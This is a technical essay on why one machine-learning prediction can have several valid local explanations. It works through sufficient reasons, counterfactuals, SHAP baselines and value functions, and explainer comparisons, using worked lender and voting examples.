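# Why one prediction can have several valid explanations, and how the stability of an explanation is defined

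## Local explanations and what would make one unique

A local explanation says why a trained machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as why a bank's model rejected a loan application or why an image classifier labelled a photograph as a wolf. Most methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a finished model that is too complicated to read directly. Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. Automated systems now help decide who gets a loan, a place on a graduate programme or a job interview, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act already gives affected people a right to an explanation.

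A decision often has several correct explanations, although people usually speak of *the* explanation. In the broad sense, explanation multiplicity is the existence of several valid but different explanations for one prediction, whatever the cause. Some papers use the phrase more narrowly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the variation that appears when one explanation method runs repeatedly on the same task and input. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) lists it among the ways models with similar overall performance can differ.

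### A lender's decision

We write f for the trained model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) for an input with d features. The explainer E takes the model and the input and returns an explanation E(f, x). Some explainers also need reference values to replace features they treat as absent. These values come from either a single input, called the baseline b, or a distribution of inputs, called the background.

A lender's model, for example, approves applicants who have a verified income (A) and either savings (B), a guarantor (C), or both. This rule is f(x) = A ∧ (B ∨ C), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". One applicant has all three, so x = (1, 1, 1) and the model approves her. Why does the model approve her?

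"Because she has a verified income and savings" is a true answer, since those two facts are enough for approval with or without the guarantor. "Because she has a verified income and a guarantor" is true by the same test, since she would be approved even without her savings. Neither answer can be shortened, because none of the three facts is enough for a loan on its own. No further fact about the model would settle whether the savings or the guarantor was the "real" reason, because the rule treats them alike.

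Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, discuss a college applicant, Greg, in the same position. The admissions rule requires a pass in the entrance exam plus any one of three things: an earlier application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed, had applied before and had worked, so two different pairs of facts are each enough to admit him. Darwiche and Hirth would not say that the college admitted him "because" of either pair, since they reserve that word for decisions with only one such set of facts. Every decision does have a complete reason, which joins all the alternatives with "or" and is unique up to logical equivalence. For the lender's applicant, it is "a verified income, and savings or a guarantor", which is also the lender's entire rule. A unique answer is therefore available, but it is longer. A decision can have a very large number of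 alternatives, as Darwiche and Hirth note, and the complete reason may then be more than an applicant could take in.

### What explainers return

The simplest local explanation is the gradient, ∇f(x), which gives how fast the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. The gradient requires a smooth numerical output, such as a score or a probability, so it can't explain the lender's yes-or-no rule. Researchers often average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, or add it up along a path from the baseline to x (integrated gradients).

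LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near x with a simpler one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first recode the input as a row of on/off switches, such as one per word of a text or one per patch of an image. The program then makes random neighbours of x by turning some switches off, runs the model on each, weights each neighbour by its closeness to x, and fits a linear model to the results with a cap on the number of features. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where π_x measures closeness to x, L is the weighted squared error of g against the original model f, and Ω penalises complexity. The user sees the coefficients of g. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the coefficients might show that sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts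 against it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature a number. SHAP treats the features as players in a game and uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the features of x are revealed one at a time, each can change the expected prediction. A feature's attribution φᵢ is the average change it makes over every possible order of revealing. The attributions add up to the prediction when combined with φ₀, the expected prediction before any feature is known, so f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d. While some features are still hidden, the explainer has to replace them, usually with values from a background sample. An exact calculation covers 2^(d−1) subsets for each feature, so the versions of SHAP that work on any model estimate the attributions by sampling.

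The lender's two answers are explanations that list facts without scores. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced this as the "PI-explanation", and Darwiche and Hirth adopted the newer name. A set is minimal if removing any value would break the guarantee, so one sufficient reason can be larger than another. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a rejected college applicant has one sufficient reason consisting of an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average and a failed interview, and another consisting of a failed essay and a failed interview.

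An anchor gives a weaker guarantee: it is a rule that x satisfies, such as "income above 30,000 and age between 25 and 40", and inputs that satisfy it mostly receive the same label as x. Its precision is the share of these inputs that receive x's label, and its coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) group anchors with sufficient reasons because both pick out a part of the input that is meant to be sufficient for the prediction.

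A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different prediction. An example is the same applicant without a verified income, whom the lender would reject. Günther and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label, found by minimising the size of the change, so every input closer to x is guaranteed to keep x's label. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. Practical programs mostly run a local search and return the weak kind, so closer inputs may also have a different label.

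### What has to be fixed

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For local explanations in general, five things must be specified before it makes sense to ask for a single answer.

1. The model. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently, and an explanation belongs to one of them. Someone also has to choose which number to explain, since a class score, a probability and a loss are different functions of the same input.

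2. The input, including what counts as a feature. Scores for single pixels are not comparable with scores for patches of the same photograph.

3. The question. Asking which facts were enough for the approval gives "income and savings" or "income and guarantor". Asking what the approval could not do without gives a different list: the verified income, and at least one of savings and guarantor. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* works through a formula of just this shape, with two sufficient reasons and two necessary ones that do not coincide.

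4. The reference point. If the comparison is with someone who has none of the three assets, a verified income has a strong claim to credit. If it is with someone who has a verified income but neither savings nor a guarantor, income accounts for none of the difference, because both people have it. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two numbers, and they count both answers as valid relative to their baselines.

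5. The random seed, which fixes the random draws in a program. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because it weights the neighbours by closeness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling of those neighbours as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. SHAP has a similar exposure. Hwang and colleagues ran the same SHAP estimator twice on one loan refusal, for an applicant they name Alice. The first run put credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration at the top; the second put savings status, checking account status and credit history there. The model, the input and the refusal had not changed.

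Some methods need only part of this list. A sufficient reason requires no baseline, and a program can find one without random draws. But fixing everything may still leave more than one answer. In the case of the lender's applicant, two pairs of facts satisfy the definition for the same model, person and question.

### Three claims about uniqueness

Someone who calls an explanation unique may mean that only one explanation fits the definition, that the computation returns only one, or that one explanation is the right one for the person reading it. An explanation can easily be unique in one of these senses but not in another.

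Günther and colleagues observe that gradient and SHAP explanations are always unique, while anchors and counterfactuals need not be. For anchors and counterfactuals, they work with a set of admissible explanations, and the explainer returns one of them. Counterfactuals need not be unique because two changed inputs can lie equally close to x. SHAP's uniqueness follows from Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one additive explanation meets three conditions: the attributions sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But the theorem holds for a given mapping from "present" and "absent" to actual inputs, so it applies only after someone has decided what absence means. Günther and colleagues also assume that every quantity can be evaluated exactly,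 which sets aside the sampling problem.

Sometimes no explanation satisfies a definition. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that an explainer can give a sufficient explanation for every input only if no input is a selectable part of another input with a different label. Such overlap cannot occur in a table with fixed columns, so the lender's applicant always has at least one sufficient reason. In text, however, "great" is a positive review and also part of the negative review "not great", so no part of the shorter review guarantees its label.

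A program can return one explanation when several are valid, or several when the definition allows only one. Weinbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a classification may have several explanations, but they still define the explainer as a function, because one can be chosen. A program for the lender might start from all three facts and try to drop them one by one, beginning with the guarantor. It would drop the guarantor, fail to drop anything else, and return "income and savings" on every run. If it began with the savings, it would return "income and guarantor" every time. This consistency comes from the order in which the programmer listed the features. With SHAP, the definition gives one answer for Alice once the model and background distribution are fixed, but the sampled computation still returned two different rankings.

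No theorem about definitions settles whether an explanation is right for its reader. If the applicant is about to spend her savings, she needs the answer "income and guarantor", which assures her that the approval does not depend on them. If her guarantor wants to withdraw, she needs the other explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the best form also depends on the reader, since a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted features. An explanation can also be unique and repeatable but useless to everyone. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient explainer will correctly return all zeros for nearly every applicant.

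Researchers also lack settled terms for how explanations vary. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers using "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. "Stability" also has two common senses. One is repeatability, which means that the explainer gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same model and input. The other is local robustness, which means that a small change in the input never produces a large change in the explanation.

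## Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals: several correct answers by definition

Two explanations of why the lender's model approved its applicant are correct, because both meet the definition of a sufficient reason. With a few dozen features instead of three, billions of explanations can meet that definition.

### Two definitions

Let N be the set of all features and S some subset of it. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if every input z that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction:

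for every z, if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls it an abductive explanation (AXp) and describes it as an irreducible answer to the question "Why?".

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not something else?". A subset Y of the features can change the prediction if some input z agrees with x on every feature outside Y and has f(z) ≠ f(x). Y is a contrastive explanation if it can change the prediction and no smaller set inside it can.

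In this notation, the approved applicant's two sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {A, C}, where A is her verified income, B her savings and C her guarantor. Her contrastive explanations are {A}, because she would not get the loan without the income, and {B, C}, because with the income she would still get the loan unless she lost both the savings and the guarantor.

To check that no smaller part of a sufficient set is sufficient on its own, it is enough to remove each feature in turn and test the rest. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so if any smaller subset works, then some subset with just one feature removed works too. A set of 20 features therefore needs only 20 checks, although it has over a million subsets. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* that this cuts the number of checks from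 exponential to linear.

### Finding one reason by deletion

The standard procedure for finding a sufficient reason relies on this shortcut:

1. Hold every feature at its value in x, so that S = N.
2. Take the next feature in some fixed order and ask whether the rest of S would still guarantee the prediction without it.
3. If so, free the feature for good. If not, keep it in S.
4. Return S once every feature has had its turn.

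Marques-Silva applies this procedure to a decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. The tree tests five squares to reach one particular answer. He starts from three squares that already guarantee the answer, and the procedure keeps the first, frees the second and keeps the third. This leaves the top-right and bottom-right squares. An explanation read directly from the tree's path would also include three squares that make no difference.

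For the lender's applicant, three of the six possible orders return {A, B} and three return {A, C}, depending on whether the program reaches the guarantor or the savings first. For any model, every sufficient reason is the output of some order, because a program that first tries the features outside that reason can free all of them and then can't free any others.

Step 2 takes most of the computation because it must cover every input that agrees with x on the features still held. A program usually passes this check to a logic solver, which searches for a counterexample. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) gives the number of solver calls for an arbitrary logical formula as proportional to the number of features. According to Marques-Silva, decision trees are easy to explain this way, random forests are hard in theory but manageable in practice, and the algorithms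 he surveys still cannot handle large neural networks. For any model, a single run returns only one reason and does not show whether others exist.

### Each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. It is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. Marques-Silva sets out a duality result that builds on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. The sufficient reasons of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

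If a set of features S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then changing the features in Y can alter the prediction while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change outside S alters the prediction, so the features outside S contain a contrastive explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The other half follows in the same way, with the roles of sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations exchanged.

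In the lender's case, a set that hits both {A} and {B, C} needs A and either B or C, which gives {A, B} and {A, C}. Conversely, A alone hits both {A, B} and {A, C}, and a set without A must contain both B and C to hit them.

Duality also implies that a prediction has exactly one sufficient reason when, and only when, each of its contrastive explanations is a single feature. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small classifier that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. It labels an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 as a dolphin. Adding gills would change the label, and so would changing the length to 4. There are no other contrastive explanations, so "no gills and a length of 5" is the only sufficient reason. The lender's applicant has two sufficient reasons because the prediction changes only if she loses both her savings and her guarantor.

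### How many reasons there can be

The number of sufficient reasons grows very fast when features can stand in for one another. Take a majority vote over 21 yes/no features, all of them "yes". Any 11 of the votes guarantee the result, but no 10 do, because the other 11 could all turn to "no". There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 votes from 21, and each is a sufficient reason. Two of these reasons may share only one vote. The contrastive explanations are the same 352,716 sets, since switching any 11 votes reverses the result and switching only 10 doesn't.

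No model with 21 features can have more sufficient reasons for a single prediction. No sufficient reason contains another, and Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, limits such a collection of sets to this number. Yet a majority vote is a very simple model. It is a linear classifier with equal weights, which a single artificial neuron can compute.

A single decision by a decision tree can also have many sufficient reasons, even though trees are considered easy to interpret because a user can follow the path to each decision. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that in a tree over n yes/no features with a depth of only log₂(n+1), an instance can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) sufficient reasons, rounded down. With 63 features, such a tree tests only six of them for each applicant, yet one of its decisions can have more than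 431,000 sufficient reasons.

Counts on real data can be far larger. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 public datasets and counted the sufficient reasons for up to 100 decisions per tree. On a dataset of loans, the median decision had about 459 trillion. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664, and the two reasons shown in the paper differ in many pixels. Counts were much lower on some other datasets, such as COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and had a median of 16.

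The median loan decision had only 157 contrastive explanations. The number is small because each one comes from a path in the tree to the opposite label, so there can't be more of them than there are leaves with that label. For each such path, a program collects the tests on which x goes the other way, then discards any collection that contains a smaller one. This takes polynomial time. The sufficient reasons are the hitting sets of the resulting list, and even a short list can have an enormous number of hitting sets.

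Marques-Silva suggests that the disagreements researchers have found between explainers may be cases where each explainer gives a different sufficient reason. This can be true of explainers that return sufficient reasons, because two such reasons can overlap very little and both be correct. It need not apply to methods without that guarantee. Marques-Silva himself cites an explanation of a refused loan that was equally consistent with an approved one, so it was not a sufficient reason for the refusal.

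### Shorter reasons and impossible inputs

An obvious way to reduce the number of sufficient reasons is to prefer the shortest. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes the idea that smaller reasons are more useful as a typical assumption in the literature. Sometimes this preference leaves only one reason. In Audemard and colleagues' toy tree for recognising Cattleya orchids, one plant has two sufficient reasons. One is that it has fragrant flowers and is sympodial, meaning that it grows sideways from shoot to shoot. The other is that it has one or two leaves, has large flowers and is sympodial. The first is preferred because it is shorter.

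But the lender's two reasons are equally long, and so are all 352,716 in the vote. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) defines a minimum-size explanation as one that is no longer than any other, so several can tie. Audemard and colleagues proved that the number of ties can also be exponential. A tree with 83 nodes over 41 features, for instance, can give one instance 1,048,576 reasons of the shortest length. Similarly, if a lender asked for a verified income plus one item from each of k pairs like "savings or guarantor", an applicant with everything would have 2ᵏ reasons, all of the same length.

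In practice, counting only the shortest reasons leaves far fewer. On the loan data, Audemard and colleagues found that this reduced the median number from 459 trillion to three, although the maximum was still 192. On three of the 90 datasets, some instances had at least 10,000 shortest reasons, the limit at which they stopped counting. For a decision tree, deletion finds some sufficient reason quickly, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For linear models, there is a fast exact algorithm, which Fernandes and Rocha build on.

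Another approach is to exclude impossible inputs. The guarantee in the definition covers every combination of feature values, including those no applicant could have. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from people with savings or a guarantor. A verified income then guarantees approval, and {A} is the only sufficient reason. Suppose instead that guarantors sign only for people with a verified income. Having a guarantor then implies having a verified income, so {C} is sufficient by itself. {A, B} is still a sufficient reason, so the applicant still has two.

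Constraints can also add reasons. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a model that uses only one feature. Without constraints, each of its decisions has one sufficient reason. Suppose that feature records the result of the 21-way vote and the other features are the votes themselves. If all the votes are "yes", any 11 of them guarantee the recorded result and therefore the prediction, so the number of reasons rises from one to 352,717. Cooper and Amgoud call the additional reasons superfluous because the model doesn't use the votes.

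Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing reasons by coverage, the set of possible inputs each reason applies to. A reason is eliminated if another sufficient set covers everything it covers and more. The recorded result covers every case in which a given set of 11 votes are all "yes", along with many others, so only the recorded result remains. But with the lender's second constraint, both reasons remain. {C} covers an applicant without savings and {A, B} covers one without a guarantor, so neither reason's coverage includes the other's. Cooper and Amgoud acknowledge that several reasons may remain. If two reasons cover exactly the same inputs, they keep one but don't specify which.

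These coverage checks are harder to compute than ordinary sufficient reasons, so Cooper and Amgoud also consider an easier but less reliable version that tests only the inputs in a dataset. For example, the explanations might be that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both hold as long as the dataset has no platypus, which lays eggs and milks its young. A guarantee that covers only a small neighbourhood of x also leaves out inputs, and it too can change which sets count as sufficient.

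### Counterfactuals under one fixed model

A contrastive explanation lists the features to change, and a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls the two closely connected. For yes/no features, the list already determines the new values, but for a feature such as income, one contrastive explanation may correspond to any number of counterfactuals.

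A second applicant has a verified income but neither savings nor a guarantor, and the lender rejects her. The only sufficient reason for the rejection is that she has no savings and no guarantor. But if she asks what she should change, there are two correct answers, because either savings or a guarantor would get her approved, and the two changes are equally small.

When features are numerical, exact ties may be rarer, but the choice of distance matters more. Suppose another lender uses a score that rises by 3 points for each extra £1,000 of savings and by 2 points for each extra year in the same job. An applicant is 12 points short. If £1,000 and one year count as changes of equal size, the four usual distances give this advice:

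| Distance | What it measures | Smallest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | at least £4,000 more savings, or at least six more years in the job |
| L1 | sum of the changes | £4,000 more savings |
| L2 | straight-line distance | about £2,770 more savings and 1.85 more years |
| L∞ | largest single change | £2,400 more savings and 2.4 more years |

The advice also depends on the units. If the lender counts savings in steps of £500, £4,000 becomes eight steps, and the advice under the L1 distance changes to six more years in the job.

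Published methods differ in this way. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) lists one method that minimises L2 distance, one that minimises L0 and one that trades L1 distance against a target score. A fourth looks for the input most likely to belong to the other class within a maximum distance. *GeCo* (2021) uses a weighted mix of L0, L1 and L∞, so its users must choose the weights as well. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review of the field, finds that researchers rarely justify how they combine such criteria.

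In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms returned widely varying explanations for one person in the Australian Credit dataset. This single case doesn't show how often algorithms disagree this much, but *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) also reports, from earlier experiments, that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. All of these differences arise with the model held fixed.

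Two counterfactuals can both satisfy the definition and still differ in quality. Laugel and colleagues trained a classifier on a two-feature version of the iris flower dataset and used two methods to generate a counterfactual for the same flower. They scored each counterfactual by taking its distance from the nearest real flower of the new class and dividing it by the distance between that flower and its own nearest neighbour. One method scored 0.82. The other scored 12.98, so its imaginary flower was very unlike the real ones. In a credit setting, the equivalent would be advice that nobody could follow, such as Laugel and colleagues' example of telling a customer to earn a negative amount of money.

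Many methods therefore restrict which features may change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) limits the search to features the person can act upon. This removes some counterfactuals, but someone has to decide which features those are. The applicant who is 12 points short should stay in her job for six more years if she can't save any more, and should save £4,000 if she is about to retire. *CARE* (2021) separates constraints that apply to everyone, such as a fixed race, from individual preferences. A lender can set the constraints in advance but has to ask each applicant about her preferences. *MCCE* (2021) adds a category for features such as a credit score, which a person can't change directly but which may rise if she closes some lines of credit. Treating the score as fixed can lead to different advice than letting it change.

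Researchers disagree about whether having several counterfactuals is a problem. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) describes the lack of uniqueness as a possible problem, because it is unclear which counterfactuals to show a user, or how many. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) presents it as an advantage, since a person who receives several is more likely to find one they can act on. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that having many is not necessarily a problem, because a program can rank them by their relevance to the user. Ranking makes a long list manageable, but it requires a measure of relevance. Two lenders with the same model could choose different measures and give the same applicant different advice.

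## Attribution scores: how the definition and the reference point change the answer

The definition of a sufficient reason allows one decision to have many of them. SHAP gives exactly one attribution once someone has decided what the model's output would be if some of the features were unknown. Three reasonable choices give three quite different but valid attributions for the lender's approved applicant.

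### The Shapley formula and the value function

A value function v assigns a number to every subset S of the features N: the output to expect when only the features in S are known. With every feature known, v(N) is the prediction f(x). With none known, v(∅) is the starting point. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every subset S that leaves out i.

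The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all d! orders of revealing the features that place exactly the members of S before i. With three features, this weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one member, and 1/3 when S contains both other features. The second bracket is the change when feature i joins S.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions:

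- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with a value function that equals 1 when S contains some fixed set T and 0 otherwise. The dummy condition gives zero to every feature outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share of 1. Every value function that is zero on the empty set is a weighted sum of functions of this form, so linearity then determines the attributions for all of them.

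All four conditions are stated in terms of v, not the model f. The theorem therefore gives one attribution for each value function but doesn't determine which value function to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list the ways researchers had chosen a value function and conclude that the variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for choosing any one of them.

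Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in the better-known version of the theorem. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that three conditions are enough for uniqueness, without symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a method that always reveals the features in one fixed order meets all three. Suppose the order is income, savings, guarantor, and the lender's applicant is compared with someone who has none of the three. The method would give savings all the credit, although savings and guarantor play identical roles. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition included.

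Attribution scores also depend on which of the model's outputs is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the probability, the log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision of the same model. The explanations could differ on which feature was most important and even on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

### One approval, three references

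The lender approves applicants with a verified income (A) and either savings (B) or a guarantor (C), and the applicant has all three. Suppose the explainer replaces unknown features with those of a random applicant, in a population where each asset is an independent fair coin toss. Alternatively, it could replace them with the features of one particular person, either someone who has nothing or someone who has only a verified income. The value functions are:

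| Known features | Random applicant | Person with nothing | Person with income only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the random case, the starting point is 3/8 because half of all applicants have an income and three quarters have savings or a guarantor. The formula then gives

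φ_A = 1/3 (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 (1 − 1/2) = 11/24

φ_B = 1/3 (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 (1 − 1) = 1/12

and φ_C is also 1/12. The three add up to 5/8, which is the rise from 3/8 to 1. This attribution explains why the applicant did better than applicants do on average.

With a person who has no assets as the baseline, the applicant's three assets are revealed one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Approval comes once the income and one of the other two assets are known. The income triggers approval in the four orders where it comes second or third. Savings trigger it only in the order income, savings, guarantor, and the guarantor only in the order income, guarantor, savings. The attributions are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for savings and the guarantor, and they explain what separates the applicant from someone with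 no assets.

When the baseline already has a verified income, revealing the applicant's income doesn't change the prediction. Whichever of savings and guarantor is revealed first brings the approval, so income gets an attribution of 0, and savings and guarantor get 1/2 each. These scores explain her approval by comparison with a person who has only an income.

So a verified income can be by far the most important feature or not matter at all, for the same model and the same applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as useful. For an applicant whom a lender has turned down, they suggest a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then get a score of zero, and all the attribution goes to features she can change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline and the applicant has to understand the choice. When no single baseline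 stands out, they propose averaging over many, which amounts to using a background distribution.

A background distribution is a choice too. Hwang and colleagues treat it as part of what the explainer is estimating, so two backgrounds have two different correct answers. Some users of SHAP, for instance, replace the training data with a few cluster centres to save time. A perfect calculation on the cluster centres would still not be an estimate of the Shapley values for the full data. (Drawing the background at random adds variation of another kind, between one run and the next.)

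### Correlated features

In the random case above, each asset was independent of the others, so it made no difference whether the explainer took account of the known features when filling in the unknown ones. For correlated features it does make a difference, and there are two main options:

- The interventional value function draws the unknown features from the background regardless of the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
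- The conditional value function averages the output only over inputs that match x on the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model outputs its first feature, f = x₁, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first. Both equal 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. For an input where both are 1, v(∅) = 1/2 and v(N) = 1, so there is 1/2 to divide between the two features.

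The interventional version draws x₁ at random even when x₂ is known, so v({2}) = 1/2 and v({1}) = 1, and x₁ gets the full 1/2. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so v({2}) is also 1. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets the full 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4.

Researchers describe the interventional answer as true to the model and the conditional answer as true to the data. The main argument against conditioning, from Sundararajan and Najmi, is that a feature the model never uses can get credit. If x₂ were a protected characteristic that the lender deliberately left out of the model, the conditional attribution would make it look as if the model used it. In their experiment on predicting diabetes progression, a linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still had nonzero conditional attributions. Sarpong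 and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum similarly argued that conditioning confuses association with causation.

The argument against the interventional calculation is that it runs the model on inputs that don't exist. Finding v({2}) requires running the model on an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, although one feature is a copy of the other. The training data contained no information about how to handle such an input. Sarpong and Commey attribute this argument to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were writing about risk management.

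Because one feature copies the other, the models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on every input that can occur. Their interventional attributions are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), while their conditional attributions are all (1/4, 1/4). Someone who cares only about how the system treats real people has good reason to want the same explanation for all three models. An engineer who needs to know what happens if the source of x₂ breaks down has good reason to want explanations that distinguish them. Neither value function can serve both people, so neither is the right choice in general.

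The conditional version also has a practical problem, because the explainer has to estimate how the features depend on each other. The simplest estimate averages over the training rows that match x on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails for continuous features. If no other row shares any of x's exact values, knowing one feature leaves x as the only match. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same attribution, whatever the model. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on the cutoff chosen for "nearby".

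This is a fair reason to use the interventional version by default, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for decision trees and tree ensembles. They would add the conditional version when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another. They also mention a compromise by Frye and colleagues, which fills in the unknown features only with values that produce realistic inputs, but requires a second model to decide what is realistic.

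Chance in training may determine which of the three models a lender ends up with. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry largely the same information.

### Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

Even with the baseline fixed and no correlations to worry about, the main explainers compute different things. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216, with a baseline of (0, 0). They give the results for integrated gradients and for SHAP, and the other two are easy to work out:

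| Explainer | What it computes | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | rate of change of the output at x | 108 | 108 |
| Integrated gradients | rate of change added up along the straight line from baseline to x | 180 | 36 |
| SHAP | average jump when the feature switches from its baseline value to its value in x | 170 | 46 |
| LIME | slope of a weighted linear fit to switched-on and switched-off inputs | 185 | 61 |

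The gradients are equal because the model adds the two features before cubing them, so one more unit of either has the same effect. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path from the reference point by the distance the feature moves, which gives a ratio of 5 to 1. SHAP changes each feature in a single step. Changing x₁ from 0 to 5 raises the output by 125 if x₂ is still 0 and by 215 if x₂ is already 1, so the SHAP score for x₁ is the average, 170.

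LIME's result depends on how it weights the neighbours. The figures in the table assume that switching a feature to 0 halves a neighbour's weight and that there is no penalty for complexity. The two slopes add up to 246 rather than 216 because LIME fits the whole neighbourhood and does not require the attributions to add up to the difference in output between x and the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients do require this. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights turns LIME's regression into SHAP. These weights are infinite at x and at the baseline, so the fit must be exact at both, and in this example the regression returns 170 and 46.

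All four rows are correct, because each gives the quantity its definition describes. They would contradict each other only if they all measured one thing called "importance", and no such quantity exists apart from the definitions. An applicant who wants to know which feature to raise by one unit needs the gradient. But the gradient doesn't divide up the difference between her and the baseline, because it gives rates per unit. In this example the two rates happen to add up to the actual difference, 216, but multiplying them by the distances of 5 and 1 gives 540 and 108, which add up to three times that difference.

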